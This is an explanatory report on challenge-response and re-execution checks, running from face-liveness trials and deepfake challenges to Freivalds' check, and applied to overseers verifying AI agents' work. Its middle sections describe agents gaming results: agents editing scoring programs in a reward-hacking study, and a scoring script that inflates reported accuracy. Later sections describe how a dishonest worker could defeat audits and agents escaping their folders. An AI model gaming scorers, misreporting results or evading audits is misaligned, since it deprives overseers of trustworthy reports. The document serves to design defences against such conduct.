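Both of the active systems that stopped every attack rejected too many genuine users. Paravision's passive system let some attacks through but had the lowest combined error. Biometric Update's *Paravision scores leading combined error rate in DHS S&T's liveness detection demo*, citing the company's announcement, reports that the system rejected 0.3% of genuine users and accepted 3.3% of attacks.

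The demonstration also tested software that checks whether identity cards are authentic. DHS recommended choosing document-checking systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST included the recommendation in its current digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4. The 10% figure is not a standard for liveness tests.

### The 2025 rally

DHS followed the demonstration with the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) in 2025, and the liveness results came out in 2026. Paravision (2026) describes a test with 645 volunteers, three phone models, six active systems and 12 passive ones. Attacks fell into three classes by the effort they require. Class A covers printouts and screen replays, class B covers masks and cutout photographs, and class C covers attacks that use specialised hardware or other costlier methods.

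DHS based the rally's benchmarks on the earlier results, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Launches Remote Identity Validation Rally*. Systems could now reject up to 5% of genuine users and still pass, up from 3% in 2024, so a 2025 pass is not directly comparable with a 2024 pass. DHS also set stricter goals above the pass marks, such as a transaction time of 20 seconds for active systems.

The published attack figures are worst-case error rates. Incode, a company with entries in both tracks, explains that each system's APCER is its error rate on the worst kind of attack in its worst class. A system that stopped every attack of three kinds but missed 13% of a fourth would have a published rate of 13%.

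Three systems stood out:

| System | Track | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-A2 (Identy.io) | Active | 0% | 6% | 18.1 seconds per transaction |
| PAD-A5 (Idemia) | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds per transaction |
| PAD-P9 (Paravision) | Passive | 1.7% | 0.5% or less | 2.3 seconds of processing |

IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its system was the only active one to meet every threshold, and Paravision's was the only passive one. Identy.io's system exceeded the limit on false rejections by one percentage point, but only on iPhones. On Android phones it rejected 3.4% of genuine users, well within the limit. The figures for IDEMIA and Paravision come from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, and those for Identy.io from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD,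 Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

The other 15 systems did worse. Two of the six active systems met the limit on false rejections, and three met the limit on attacks. Eight of the 12 passive systems met the limit on false rejections, but only Paravision's also met the limit on attacks. According to Paravision, the next-best passive system let through attacks at eight times the rate of Paravision's, which would be about 14%. DHS published the results without company names, and mostly companies with good results identified themselves, so the named systems are a poor guide to what a typical buyer would get. This should change, since DHS plans to publish named results from a third rally, after a second with tougher datasets and a deepfake-detection test, according to Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*.

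Liveness tests sometimes blocked the attacks that took the most effort but missed ones that took less. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that a passive system from the company Aware blocked every class C attack but still failed to meet the limit on successful attacks. It must have missed some lower-effort attacks. Aware's active system blocked every attack in classes A and B. The classes measure the attacker's effort, which is only loosely related to how hard an attack is for a particular detector to catch. Likewise, an overseer of AI agents should not readily assume that a check which exposes an elaborate fabrication will also expose a careless one.

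Good results in one test also didn't reliably carry over to another. Idemia's active system stopped every attack in 2024, but its 2025 entry let through 3.3% of the type of attack it handled worst. Incode's passive system had the second-lowest attack rate in its track and still missed the limit, yet a few months later the company passed the highest level of a commercial test by the laboratory iBeta with no errors of either kind. Incode says it had improved its software in the meantime. Different attacks could also explain the change in either company's results, and a different threshold could explain Idemia's. An operator can't tell which explanation is right from the published figures, so it would have to test the current version against the attacks it expects to face.

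### Active against passive

Active systems did not clearly beat the best passive systems in either DHS trial. In 2024, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. In 2025, an active system had the best record against attacks, but Paravision's passive system wrongly rejected far fewer people.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 1,000 of every million presentations are attacks. By the table's figures, Identy.io's system would stop at most 17 more of those attacks than Paravision's, but it would also reject about 55,000 more genuine users. A bank could send those users to human examiners, but it would need many of them.

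The comparison is unfair to active systems in one respect, which may explain part of the gap in false rejections. Volunteers used the active systems live, so any fumbled or abandoned attempt could count against the system. The passive systems judged samples that DHS had already collected, so nobody could fail to follow an instruction.

The times are not comparable either. Paravision says its software is about ten times faster than the best active system, but its 2.3 seconds cover only the processing of an existing image, not the time a customer needs to hold up the phone and take a selfie. The 23 seconds for Idemia's system cover the whole transaction. Active systems surely take users some extra time, and their average transactions in 2024 took between 22 and almost 40 seconds, but these trials do not show how much of that time comes from the challenge.

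Identy.io's system, the only one to stop every attack in 2025, competed in the active track, but the company describes its detection as "entirely passive, requiring no gestures or user actions" in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). It differed from the passive-track entries because it ran the capture itself on the phone, while they received a finished image. Even if the user had to do nothing, as the company says, a transaction still took 18 seconds.

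None of the three trials ran the same system with and without a challenge, so their results don't show how much an unpredictable request adds. Identy.io's result is one hint that control over how the evidence is collected may matter more than the request, though it comes from a vendor with a product to sell. If that holds for AI agents, much of the value of rerunning their work would come from using the overseer's own machine, and a rerun could be worthwhile even if the agent expected it.

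## What makes a challenge hard to fake

A good challenge is easy for an honest responder and hard for a forger. For example, an honest video caller can turn their head in a second, but an impostor who uses software to wear someone else's face has to produce a convincing side view of that person just as quickly. Researchers have used this idea to build several tests for fake callers. A method for checking large calculations also uses it, and mathematicians can prove how often a forger would escape detection under that method.

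### Early challenges for fake callers

A deepfake is an AI-generated video, image or voice recording meant to pass for a real person. By 2022, free programs could replace a caller's face with another in real time and feed the result into a video call through a virtual camera.

*DF-Captcha* (Mirsky, 2022) proposes a defence modelled on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. To detect a deepfake, someone who receives a suspicious video call asks the caller to turn around, press on their nose or drop an object, for example, and looks for distortions in the picture. The deepfake model learns from recordings of the person it imitates, few of which show the back of the head. It also specialises in faces, so it renders spilled water or a folded shirt badly.

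Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022), in *GOTCHA*, tested eight challenges with 47 people. They required a challenge to degrade live deepfakes, be something a person can do during a call, and have details the questioner can choose at random. For example, the questioner might ask the person to turn their head 45 degrees to the left and 30 degrees down. They assumed the impostor might know which kinds of request to expect, so the random details have to make the request unpredictable. Human judges separated real responses from fake ones with an AUC of 0.886, and an automatic scoring program reached 0.801.

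AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a score separates two groups across all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the first section's made-up example of ten genuine users and ten attacks, the attack scores higher in 92 of the 100 possible pairs of one attack and one genuine user, so the AUC is 0.92.

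Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, applied the idea to cloned voices on the telephone, using tasks such as humming a tune or singing. A response has to meet four constraints. It must sound real, which is the constraint clones tend to fail. It must come from the same voice as the rest of the call, so that the impostor can't briefly switch the clone off. It must contain the requested task, so that the impostor can't simply ignore the request. And it must begin within about a second, so that the impostor can't use slower and better software. The complete system classified 91–100% of responses correctly, depending on the task, compared with 71% for the best detector for ordinary speech. The test used 20 volunteers and one cloning program from 2021.

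A challenge has to test the claim in question. Some tasks were hard for a voice clone to fake but useless for checking identity. A clone cannot clap, but an impostor can switch it off and clap in person, and the clap does not identify anyone. Coughs and hums carried so little of the speaker's voice that the identity check did poorly on them. Similarly, an agent that solves a fresh programming problem shows that it can program, but not that it did the work it reported yesterday.

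The judge also has to be able to assess unusual responses. One detector Yasur and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.952 on ordinary speech but 0.538, little better than guessing, when callers clapped while talking.

Other researchers used the light from the caller's screen, which requires no action from the caller. Gerstner and Farid (2022), in *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, changed the light and measured whether the face on camera changed with it. Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-Time Deepfakes in Video Conferencing*, displayed a simple shape and looked for its reflection in the caller's eyes. They found the reflection in the eyes of both real users they tested, but not in the fakes. They recommended varying the shape at random, because an attacker who could predict a fixed shape could draw it into the fake eyes.

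These proposals are history by now, since they faced the fakes of 2022 and earlier.

### The Brno experiment

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer than the government trials to isolating the effect of a challenge. It compares still and moving faces within the same session. Six volunteers each recorded six honest sessions and 12 in which they impersonated someone else, 108 sessions in all. Half of the impersonations used the face-swap program DeepFaceLive and half used FaceFusion. The 24 borrowed identities matched the volunteers in gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch tends to spoil the swap.

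In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then followed five to nine instructions in random order, such as turning the head, smiling, covering the mouth with a hand, or covering it while turning. One program checked that the volunteer had performed the gesture, and a separate detector called UCF scored the picture for signs of synthesis. The gesture check would achieve little by itself, because in a live face swap a real person makes the movement and the software transfers it to the fake face. The gestures are meant to strain the software until the picture shows flaws that the detector can find. The researchers used UCF as released, without training it on either face-swap program.

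The detector separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.878 while the volunteers held still, and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over all the active gestures in a session. This means it wrongly ranked about one in eight pairs of an attack and a genuine session at rest, and about one in 80 during the gestures. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement of 0.110 is 0.032 to 0.161.

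However, part of that gain probably comes from pooling. The resting score comes from one short stretch of video, and the active score is an average over at least five, so chance errors partly cancel out. A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that the gestures make no difference, and that the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for real and fake sessions. Averaging $m$ stretches of video, with a fraction $\rho$ of the variation common to all of them, multiplies the distance between the two curves, measured in units of their width, by

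$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

If the six stretches had no variation in common ($\rho=0$), using all six would raise an AUC of 0.878 to about 0.998, a larger increase than the observed gain. But stretches from one session share a face, a room and a camera. If half of the variation were common to all six, the AUC would rise to about 0.94, which is roughly half of the observed gain. A fairer comparison would have volunteers hold still several separate times.

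The results for single gestures avoid this problem, and they are less impressive:

| Request | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Make an expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

No single kind of gesture came near 0.988. Turning the head looks useful against both programs, but with only six volunteers, the confidence intervals for these improvements include zero. The only interval that excludes zero is for a decline in detection against FaceFusion, where attacks were harder to detect when volunteers covered part of the face than when they held still. A likely explanation is FaceFusion's optional mask, which recognises objects in front of the face, such as a hand, and leaves them out of the swap. The researchers kept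 the mask on throughout, but did not repeat the sessions with it off. The decline could also be due to chance, because they made eight such comparisons without adjusting for the number.

The complete system, which combined the detectors and required the user to finish every gesture in time, let through two of the 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). Even if every session were independent, these results would be compatible with true rates of about 0.3% to 10% for missed attacks and 3% to 26% for false rejections. The researchers also excluded sessions that ran out of time and did not count them. Each of these would have been another false rejection if the volunteer was honest, or another blocked attack if the volunteer was an attacker.

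### Response time as evidence

The Brno team also measured how long it took to pass the gesture check. The median was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 seconds with FaceFusion and 4.0 seconds with DeepFaceLive. Each of the six volunteers was slower on average when impersonating someone, by 0.2 to 1.6 seconds. Response time averaged over a session separated attacks from genuine use with an AUC of 0.732, which is too weak to decide a case alone but could add to other evidence.

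Timing was most informative when volunteers covered part of their face, with an AUC of 0.800. FaceFusion produced its least suspicious pictures on this gesture, but the gesture also tended to slow the attack down. A forger who gets better at one constraint may do worse on another, which is a reason to measure several at once. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, however, because it includes the time that the software and the virtual camera need. Firc and colleagues advise each operator to calibrate the timing signal locally.

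Response time is probably less useful with AI agents. A language model can write a false sentence as quickly as a true one, and its speed depends on how busy the provider's machines are. A deadline may still help, because it limits how much work an agent can do to fabricate evidence after it learns what the overseer wants to see.

### A check with a provable error rate

Face challenges rely on tasks that current software does badly. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check whose error rate does not depend on the forger's skill. It verifies the multiplication of matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), which makes up most of the work of running a language model.

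Suppose a worker receives two $n \times n$ matrices, $A$ and $B$, and returns a matrix $C$ that is supposedly their product. The overseer wants to check that $C=AB$ without repeating the multiplication.

1. After receiving $C$, the overseer tosses a coin for each of the $n$ columns and writes down 0 or 1, which gives a random vector $r$.
2. The overseer multiplies $B$ by $r$, and then multiplies $A$ by the result, to get $A(Br)$.
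3. The overseer multiplies $C$ by $r$ to get $Cr$.
4. If the two results differ, $C$ is wrong. If they agree, the overseer accepts or repeats the check with a new $r$.

Multiplying the matrices the ordinary way takes about $n^3$ multiplications of single numbers, while one round of the check takes about $3n^2$. For $n=10{,}000$, that is a trillion compared with 300 million.

A small example shows how the check can miss an error. Take

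$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&13\end{pmatrix}$$

The worker's $C$ has a single wrong entry, 13 instead of 12. There are four possible vectors:

| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Error missed |
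| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Error caught |

The overseer catches the error whenever the coin for the second column gives a 1, which is half the time.

No false $C$ can do better than this. Let $D=AB-C$ be the matrix of errors. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has at least one entry $D_{jk}$ that is not zero. The check misses the error only if every entry of $Dr$ is zero, including the entry in row $j$, which is

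$$(Dr)_j=D_{jk}\,r_k+\sum_{i\neq k}D_{ji}\,r_i$$

Suppose all the coins except the one for column $k$ have landed, which fixes the sum on the right. Changing $r_k$ from 0 to 1 changes the total by $D_{jk}$, so the total can be zero for at most one of the two values. The check therefore detects the error with probability at least one half. If each round uses a fresh vector, the chance that a false $C$ passes $t$ rounds is at most $2^{-t}$. For 20 rounds this is 1 in 1,048,576.

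The method is still in use. *Maverick* (2026), a scheme for checking language-model computations run on someone else's machine, describes a version that draws the entries of $r$ from a much larger set of numbers. The chance of missing a wrong answer is then at most one divided by the size of that set, so one round can be enough. But the check saves no work when the task is to multiply a matrix by a single vector, because checking the answer takes as many steps as computing it.

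### The conditions for a sound challenge

Freivalds' guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and the same conditions are a good standard for other challenges.

The responder has to commit to the claim before learning the challenge. A worker who knew in advance that $r$ would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of $C$ and still pass. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes the same danger in a system for auditing language-model computations. The system splits the computation into pieces, and the worker seals a record of the values passing between them. The auditor then checks a few pieces at random. If the sealed record determines which pieces the auditor checks, a dishonest worker can seal a false record, see which pieces are selected, and try again until the selection misses the false piece. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

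The challenge also has to be unpredictable, so Lim and Yong want the random number to come from outside the worker, after the worker has sealed the record. They add that the auditor must accept only one record per request. Otherwise the worker could register many in advance and present whichever one best suits the random choice.

The overseer has to be able to judge the response. In Freivalds' check this means comparing two lists of numbers. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out what happens when a person does the checking and sometimes slips. If $q$ is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least $c$, then a false claim passes with probability at most

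$$\bar q=1-c(1-q)$$

For Freivalds' check with $q=0.5$ and a person who is right nine times in ten, this gives a false claim a 0.55 chance of passing each round. Twenty rounds reduce that chance to about 1 in 160,000, but a true claim must also pass all 20. If every human error makes a true claim fail, only 12% of true claims would pass ($0.9^{20}$). Adding rounds therefore catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. In the paper's example, which assumes a much lower rate of human error, five rounds keep false acceptances below 5% and false rejections below 10%. Four rounds are too few to guarantee the first limit, and six are too many to guarantee the second.

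Finally, repeated challenges have to be independent, and each needs a reasonable chance of catching a false claim. That chance can be small. In Lim and Yong's audit of the language model Llama-2-70B, the computation had 163 pieces. The auditor always checked the two that contain the prompt and the answer, plus three of the other 161 at random. A single false piece among those 161 therefore had a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of being checked. It would take 37 independent audits of the same fault to have an even chance of finding it, and 160 to have a 95% chance.

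Freivalds' check works much better than sampling because every round combines all the entries of $C$. Each round therefore has at least a 50% chance of detecting one wrong number among 100 million. An auditor who samples pieces will miss a single false piece unless it is in the sample, because it doesn't affect the others.

Most claims about an agent's work resemble the sampled pieces. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc use the example of a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, one being that no speaker is in two rooms at once. A person who checks random requirements one at a time, and is right nine times in ten, would need 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a flawed schedule to 5%. A person who made no mistakes could settle the matter by checking all 100 requirements once. Random checks are therefore a poor way to find a single false claim in a long report, but they work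 well when false claims are common.

### How far agents' work meets these conditions

Commitment is the easiest condition to arrange. Before announcing any check, the overseer can save the report, code and logs somewhere the agent cannot reach. The claim also has to be definite, because an agent that reported "better performance" can decide afterwards what it meant. The guarantees of Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cover one review of one fixed claim, and they do not control the errors that build up when a responder fails, revises the answer and tries again. Agents work this way, so an overseer should count the failed attempts too.

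An overseer can make a challenge partly unpredictable. An agent can guess that someone may rerun its tests, just as the impostor in Mittal and colleagues' paper may know that they will be asked to turn their head. But the overseer can still choose at random which result to repeat and which new inputs to use. This helps only if there are too many possible inputs for the agent to prepare for them all.

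Judging the response is often the hardest part. It is easy when the challenge is to run a program on a new input, because the output is either right or wrong. But Zhang, Foster and Sedoc exclude creative work, contested judgments and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input, such as the claim that a piece of software has no security holes. An overseer can refute that claim with one example, but passed checks do not give a known level of confidence in it unless the overseer knows how likely each check is to expose a hole if one exists. The overseer can work out the equivalent probability for a schedule because all its requirements can be listed, but nobody can list all the ways in which software might be insecure.

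An overseer who runs the same test suite 20 times has not reduced the risk of missing a fault to one in a million, because the runs are not independent. If the tests do not cover the fault, all 20 runs will pass. Repeats add evidence about a fixed fault only if each one could expose something the others might miss, which requires new inputs or a different kind of check.

### Why challenges age

Freivalds' check is as reliable today as it was in 1977, because the proof of its reliability doesn't depend on what the worker can do. Challenges that rely on a forger's weaknesses lose their value as those weaknesses disappear.

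Mirsky expected defenders to stay ahead because adding a new request is easier than training a model to satisfy it. The Brno results are some evidence against this. The 2022 proposals included covering the face as a challenge, but this now appears to be counterproductive against one free program. If the mask is the reason, a single improvement dealt with hands, cups and anything else that passes in front of the face, so more requests of that type would help defenders little. Yasur and colleagues were more cautious in 2023, warning that future deepfakes might not share the limitations of the ones they had tested.

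Challenges to AI agents probably differ in the same way. Asking an agent to explain its results in detail works only while agents are bad at inventing consistent details, and they are likely to get better at it. A challenge that relies on a record the overseer saved beforehand, or on a machine isolated from the agent, works however well the agent writes. But it requires that the agent be unable to break in, and agents may eventually learn to do that too.

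Firc and colleagues recommend retesting challenges whenever the attack tools change. For AI agents, this would mean planting known false claims in the work of each new model and measuring how many the challenges still catch.

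## Running the agent's work again on the overseer's machine

### The procedure

The studies in this section suggest six steps for re-execution, in which the overseer runs the agent's code again, though no single source sets out a complete procedure.

1. **Freeze the submission.** The overseer copies the code, data files, trained models and report to storage that the agent cannot change, and records a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents, so it reveals any later edit.
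2. **Start a clean environment.** This is a new virtual machine or container (an isolated set of software) with nothing left over from the agent's session.
3. **Supply trusted inputs.** The data come from the overseer's own copy and preferably include some that the agent has never seen.
4. **Supply a trusted scoring program.** This also comes from the overseer's copy, even if the agent's folder contains a program with the same name.
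5. **Run the code** and keep all output, including error messages.
6. **Compare and decide.** The overseer checks the new result against the claim, using a tolerance chosen before the run, and then accepts the claim, rejects it or investigates. A crash is usually a reason to investigate.

Suppose an agent trains a model to sort customer emails into categories and reports an accuracy of 94.0% on 2,000 test emails. The overseer loads the saved model on a clean machine and scores it on the same emails. The model sorts 1,742 of them correctly, which is 87.1%. Because the model and the emails are the same, the two results should differ by two emails at most. They differ by 138, so the agent's claim fails the check.

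The overseer investigates and finds that the model gave no answer for 147 emails. The agent's scoring script left these out and divided 1,742 by 1,853, which gives 94.0%. The agent may have done this on purpose or by mistake, but the model is worse than the agent reported.

Now suppose that the saved model really does score 94.0%. The overseer may still want to know whether the training method is that good or the agent had a lucky run. Training usually involves random choices, so each repeat produces a slightly different model. If the overseer trains the model $k$ more times and gets accuracies with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, then an honest figure from a single run should fall in this range 95% of the time, assuming that the accuracies follow a bell curve:

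$$\bar{x}\;\pm\;t_{k-1}\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

The 1 under the root accounts for luck in the agent's run, and the $1/k$ accounts for luck in the overseer's average. The factor $t_{k-1}$, from a standard statistical table, is larger when there are few repeats. If $s$ is 0.5 percentage points, the margin is 2.5 points after three repeats, 1.5 after five and 1.1 after 20. It never falls much below one point, because repeats don't remove the luck in the agent's own run. Even with many repeats, an agent that added half a point to its result would pass about five times in six, and one honest report in 20 would fail.

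Scoring the saved model again is much cheaper than retraining it, so it makes sense to do that first.

### Keeping the scorer out of the agent's reach

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) studied what happens when the scoring program is in a folder that the agent can edit. Their agents had to improve a model that predicted credit risk, recognised objects in pictures or judged whether a sentence was positive. The researchers compared the score from the agent's copy of the scoring program with a reference score. When they locked the scoring program, the reference score came from an untouched copy outside the agent's folder.

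The experiments began with a scripted attacker that tried to cheat in two ways, by editing the scoring program and by reading the test data during training. With no protection, both methods worked in every run. Locking the scorer stopped the edits, but the attacker could still train on the test answers, and a model that has memorised the answers gets a high score even from an unaltered scorer. Blocking access to the test data prevented this but left the attacker able to edit the scorer. Only the two protections together stopped both methods, which is why the procedure above requires trusted inputs as well as a trusted scorer.

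The researchers then ran ordinary agents, which they told only to improve the score. These agents never read the test data, but in half of their runs they edited the scoring program or changed how it reported results. That rate is weak evidence about current agents, because the study used TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, two small and old models. The rate was exactly half for both models, and the researchers ran two types of agent equally often, so one type may have edited the scorer every time and the other never. Locking the scorer eliminated the inflated scores.

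Even when the agent changed nothing, the reported and reference scores differed in 7 of 120 control runs with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. Atinafu and Cohen classify such mismatches as "inconclusive drift" when there is no sign of tampering or of access to the test data. An overseer who treated every mismatch as deception would have raised a false alarm in 5.8% of the control runs with TinyLlama and 3.3% of those with Qwen.

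Locking the scorer increased the ordinary agents' median running time by about 25–31%, partly because they triggered many rounds of scoring. Fully locked control runs took about 2% longer. The study did not cover agents that break out of their folder, and its log could miss files that the agent read through a separate program. Both gaps matter less if the overseer copies the finished work to another machine, although a submitted model may already contain what the agent learned from the test data.

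### Hidden state and clean environments

An agent that works for hours in one environment can leave things behind that make a program run only there. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) list typical leftovers in *HerAgent*, including temporary settings, stored copies of software packages, and commands that the agent typed but never added to its installation script. Their system, also called HerAgent, installs the software a code project needs, then reruns its installation script in a clean container and accepts the result only if the script works there too.

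To see how much the saved script matters, the researchers tested a version that repaired problems in the live environment without copying the repairs into the script. The table gives the results for 54 projects, converted from the published percentages.

| | Seemed finished | Also worked in a clean container | Also passed the benchmark's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerAgent | 52 | 52 | 49 |
| Repairs not saved | 36 | 20 | 14 |

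Sixteen of the 36 installations that seemed finished failed in a clean container. An agent that reported success in those cases would not have been lying, because the software did run in the agent's own container. The researchers deliberately handicapped this version of the agent, so ordinary agents probably fail less often.

The last column shows why overseers should use their own tests. HerAgent writes its own checks for the clean run, and three of its installations passed those checks but failed the benchmark's test.

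Running a saved script again is also different from asking an agent to do the job again. HerAgent attempted each of the 54 projects three times with the model GPT-5.4, and 24 succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. So if an overseer asked for a second installation and it failed, the failure would be weak evidence against the first.

### Rerunning research

*PaperBench* (2025) applied clean reruns to machine-learning research. An agent receives a published paper and has to reproduce its results by writing its own code, without looking at the original. It submits its files with a single script that starts all the experiments. The benchmark runs this script on a fresh machine and grades the outcome against a detailed list of criteria that the agent has not seen. The agent knows its work will be rerun, but it has to work out from the paper which results will count.

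Running everything is expensive, so PaperBench also has a cheaper variant, Code-Dev. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes Code-Dev as grading the code without running it or checking its results. That may be adequate for comparing how well agents program, but it provides no fresh evidence about the results.

Agents have since become good at the easier task of rerunning code that is known to work. According to *RECLAIM* (2026), recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, where agents run the released code of reproducible papers to recover known results. *RECLAIM* objects that a benchmark limited to papers with working code cannot show what happens when a paper lacks it.

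An overseer who delegates reruns to an AI system needs to allow for failures by the checker as well as by the agent under test. *PaperRepro* (2026) describes a system of agents that assesses whether the results of social science papers can be reproduced. The system gave the right assessment for 50.9% of 112 papers, ranging from 75.0% at the easiest level to 33.3% at the hardest. Much of the difficulty was in running the code, where the success rate fell from 86.4% to 47.4%. Newer models would probably do better than this system from March 2026.

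Missing records add to the problem. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. A seed is the starting value of a random number generator, so the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers.

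### Why honest work can fail a rerun

Outside services can also cause false alarms, since a program that looks up an exchange rate today may get a different answer tomorrow. Some actions, such as sending a payment, are not safe to repeat. An overseer can save the replies from outside services and play them back during the rerun, but the overseer's own systems must record them, because the agent could otherwise supply false replies.

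In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) measured how often a faithful rerun appears to fail. They took the records of 71 runs in which an agent based on GPT-4o had failed its task in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reran the recorded code unchanged, without calling the model, and checked whether the results matched the records. They did this once with the original study's declared settings and once with an extra step that reset the random number generator before every interaction. The table shows how many of the 71 runs matched. One run never finished, so at most 70 could match.

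| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, databases and task verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Databases and task verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Task verdict only | 70 | 70 |

With the declared settings, 29 of the 71 runs (41%) failed the strictest comparison. In 25 of these, the first difference was in text about when a login token expired. A token is a temporary pass that an app issues at login, and AppWorld picks its expiry time partly at random. All 41 runs with at most one login matched, but only one of the 30 with repeated logins did.

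The choice of what to compare therefore trades false alarms against missed differences, as the threshold in a face check does. Ignoring the printed output removes most of the false alarms. Ignoring the databases as well removes the rest, but it would also hide real differences, because the other four runs had left different information in the databases.

Two reconstructions of the same run can match on everything compared and still differ. In one case, both had the same printed output, databases and verdict. But when Liu and Lu then sent the same password-reset request to both systems, the systems stored different reset codes because their random number generators had reached different points.

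Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found the same problem in a simulation where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved the state of the simulation at 24 points, restored it later and compared what happened next with the original run. The restored runs differed in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Yet five copies restored from the same saved state always matched. The saved state did not include the random number generator's position in its sequence, and adding it removed every difference.

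Two matching reruns therefore do not show that the overseer has recreated the original run's conditions. The final score was the same in every case here, so an overseer who checked only the score would have missed the problem.

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes six conditions for replaying an agent's decision:

- the exact version of the model
- the full input, including the available tools and any stored memory
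- the random seed, or stated limits on the randomness
- a record of what the monitoring system could see
- the permissions and policies in force
- enough detail to recreate the environment and the effects of the agent's tools

None of the traces in Solozobov's small sample met all six. The records of monitoring and permissions matter mainly for working out what the agent would have done under different rules. A rerun of saved code often needs neither these records nor the model, but it does need the inputs, the seed and the environment, which are much easier to record during the original run than to reconstruct later.

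### Checking what a language model computed

Sometimes the overseer needs to rerun the language model itself, for example to check that a hosting company used the model it promised. But the same model can produce different text from the same input and seed. *LLM-42* (2026) traces this to rounding. A machine that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 a second time still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server that handles many requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are. The effect is usually tiny, but when two possible next words are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

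Some systems remove the variation. *Vosti* (2026) describes one that performs the arithmetic in the same order however the server groups its requests. Its formal proof covers the server software and the programs on the graphics chip, but assumes the compiler is correct. LLM-42 generates text in the usual way, recomputes it in groups of fixed size, and corrects any mismatch before the user sees it. *EigenAI* (2026) points out that if results are exactly repeatable, two parties can settle a dispute by checking whether their outputs are identical. Otherwise they have to agree on how much the outputs could differ without anyone cheating.

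*DiFR* (2025) instead tolerates the noise. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a random number selects one. A provider and a checker that share a seed get the same random numbers. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.600 and "no" 0.400, and the server picks "yes" whenever the random number is below 0.600. Rounding might move that boundary to 0.601, but this changes the choice only if the random number falls between the two. An honest provider's tokens will therefore nearly always match the checker's, while a provider that uses a different model will produce more mismatches.

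Compressing a model's numbers to four bits is a common way to save money. In tests, this method detected such compression within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. A variant that compares the model's internal values needed only two tokens.

These methods check how a model computed its text, not whether the text is true. If an agent falsely reports that it fixed a bug, a perfect rerun of the model will produce the same false report.

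### Machine-checked proof

Mathematical proof is the strongest case for re-execution. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step of a formal proof has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, generally by a computer. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks them. Checking a proof requires no random numbers or outside services, so the overseer can require the result to match the agent's exactly. The result also doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why.

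On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.)

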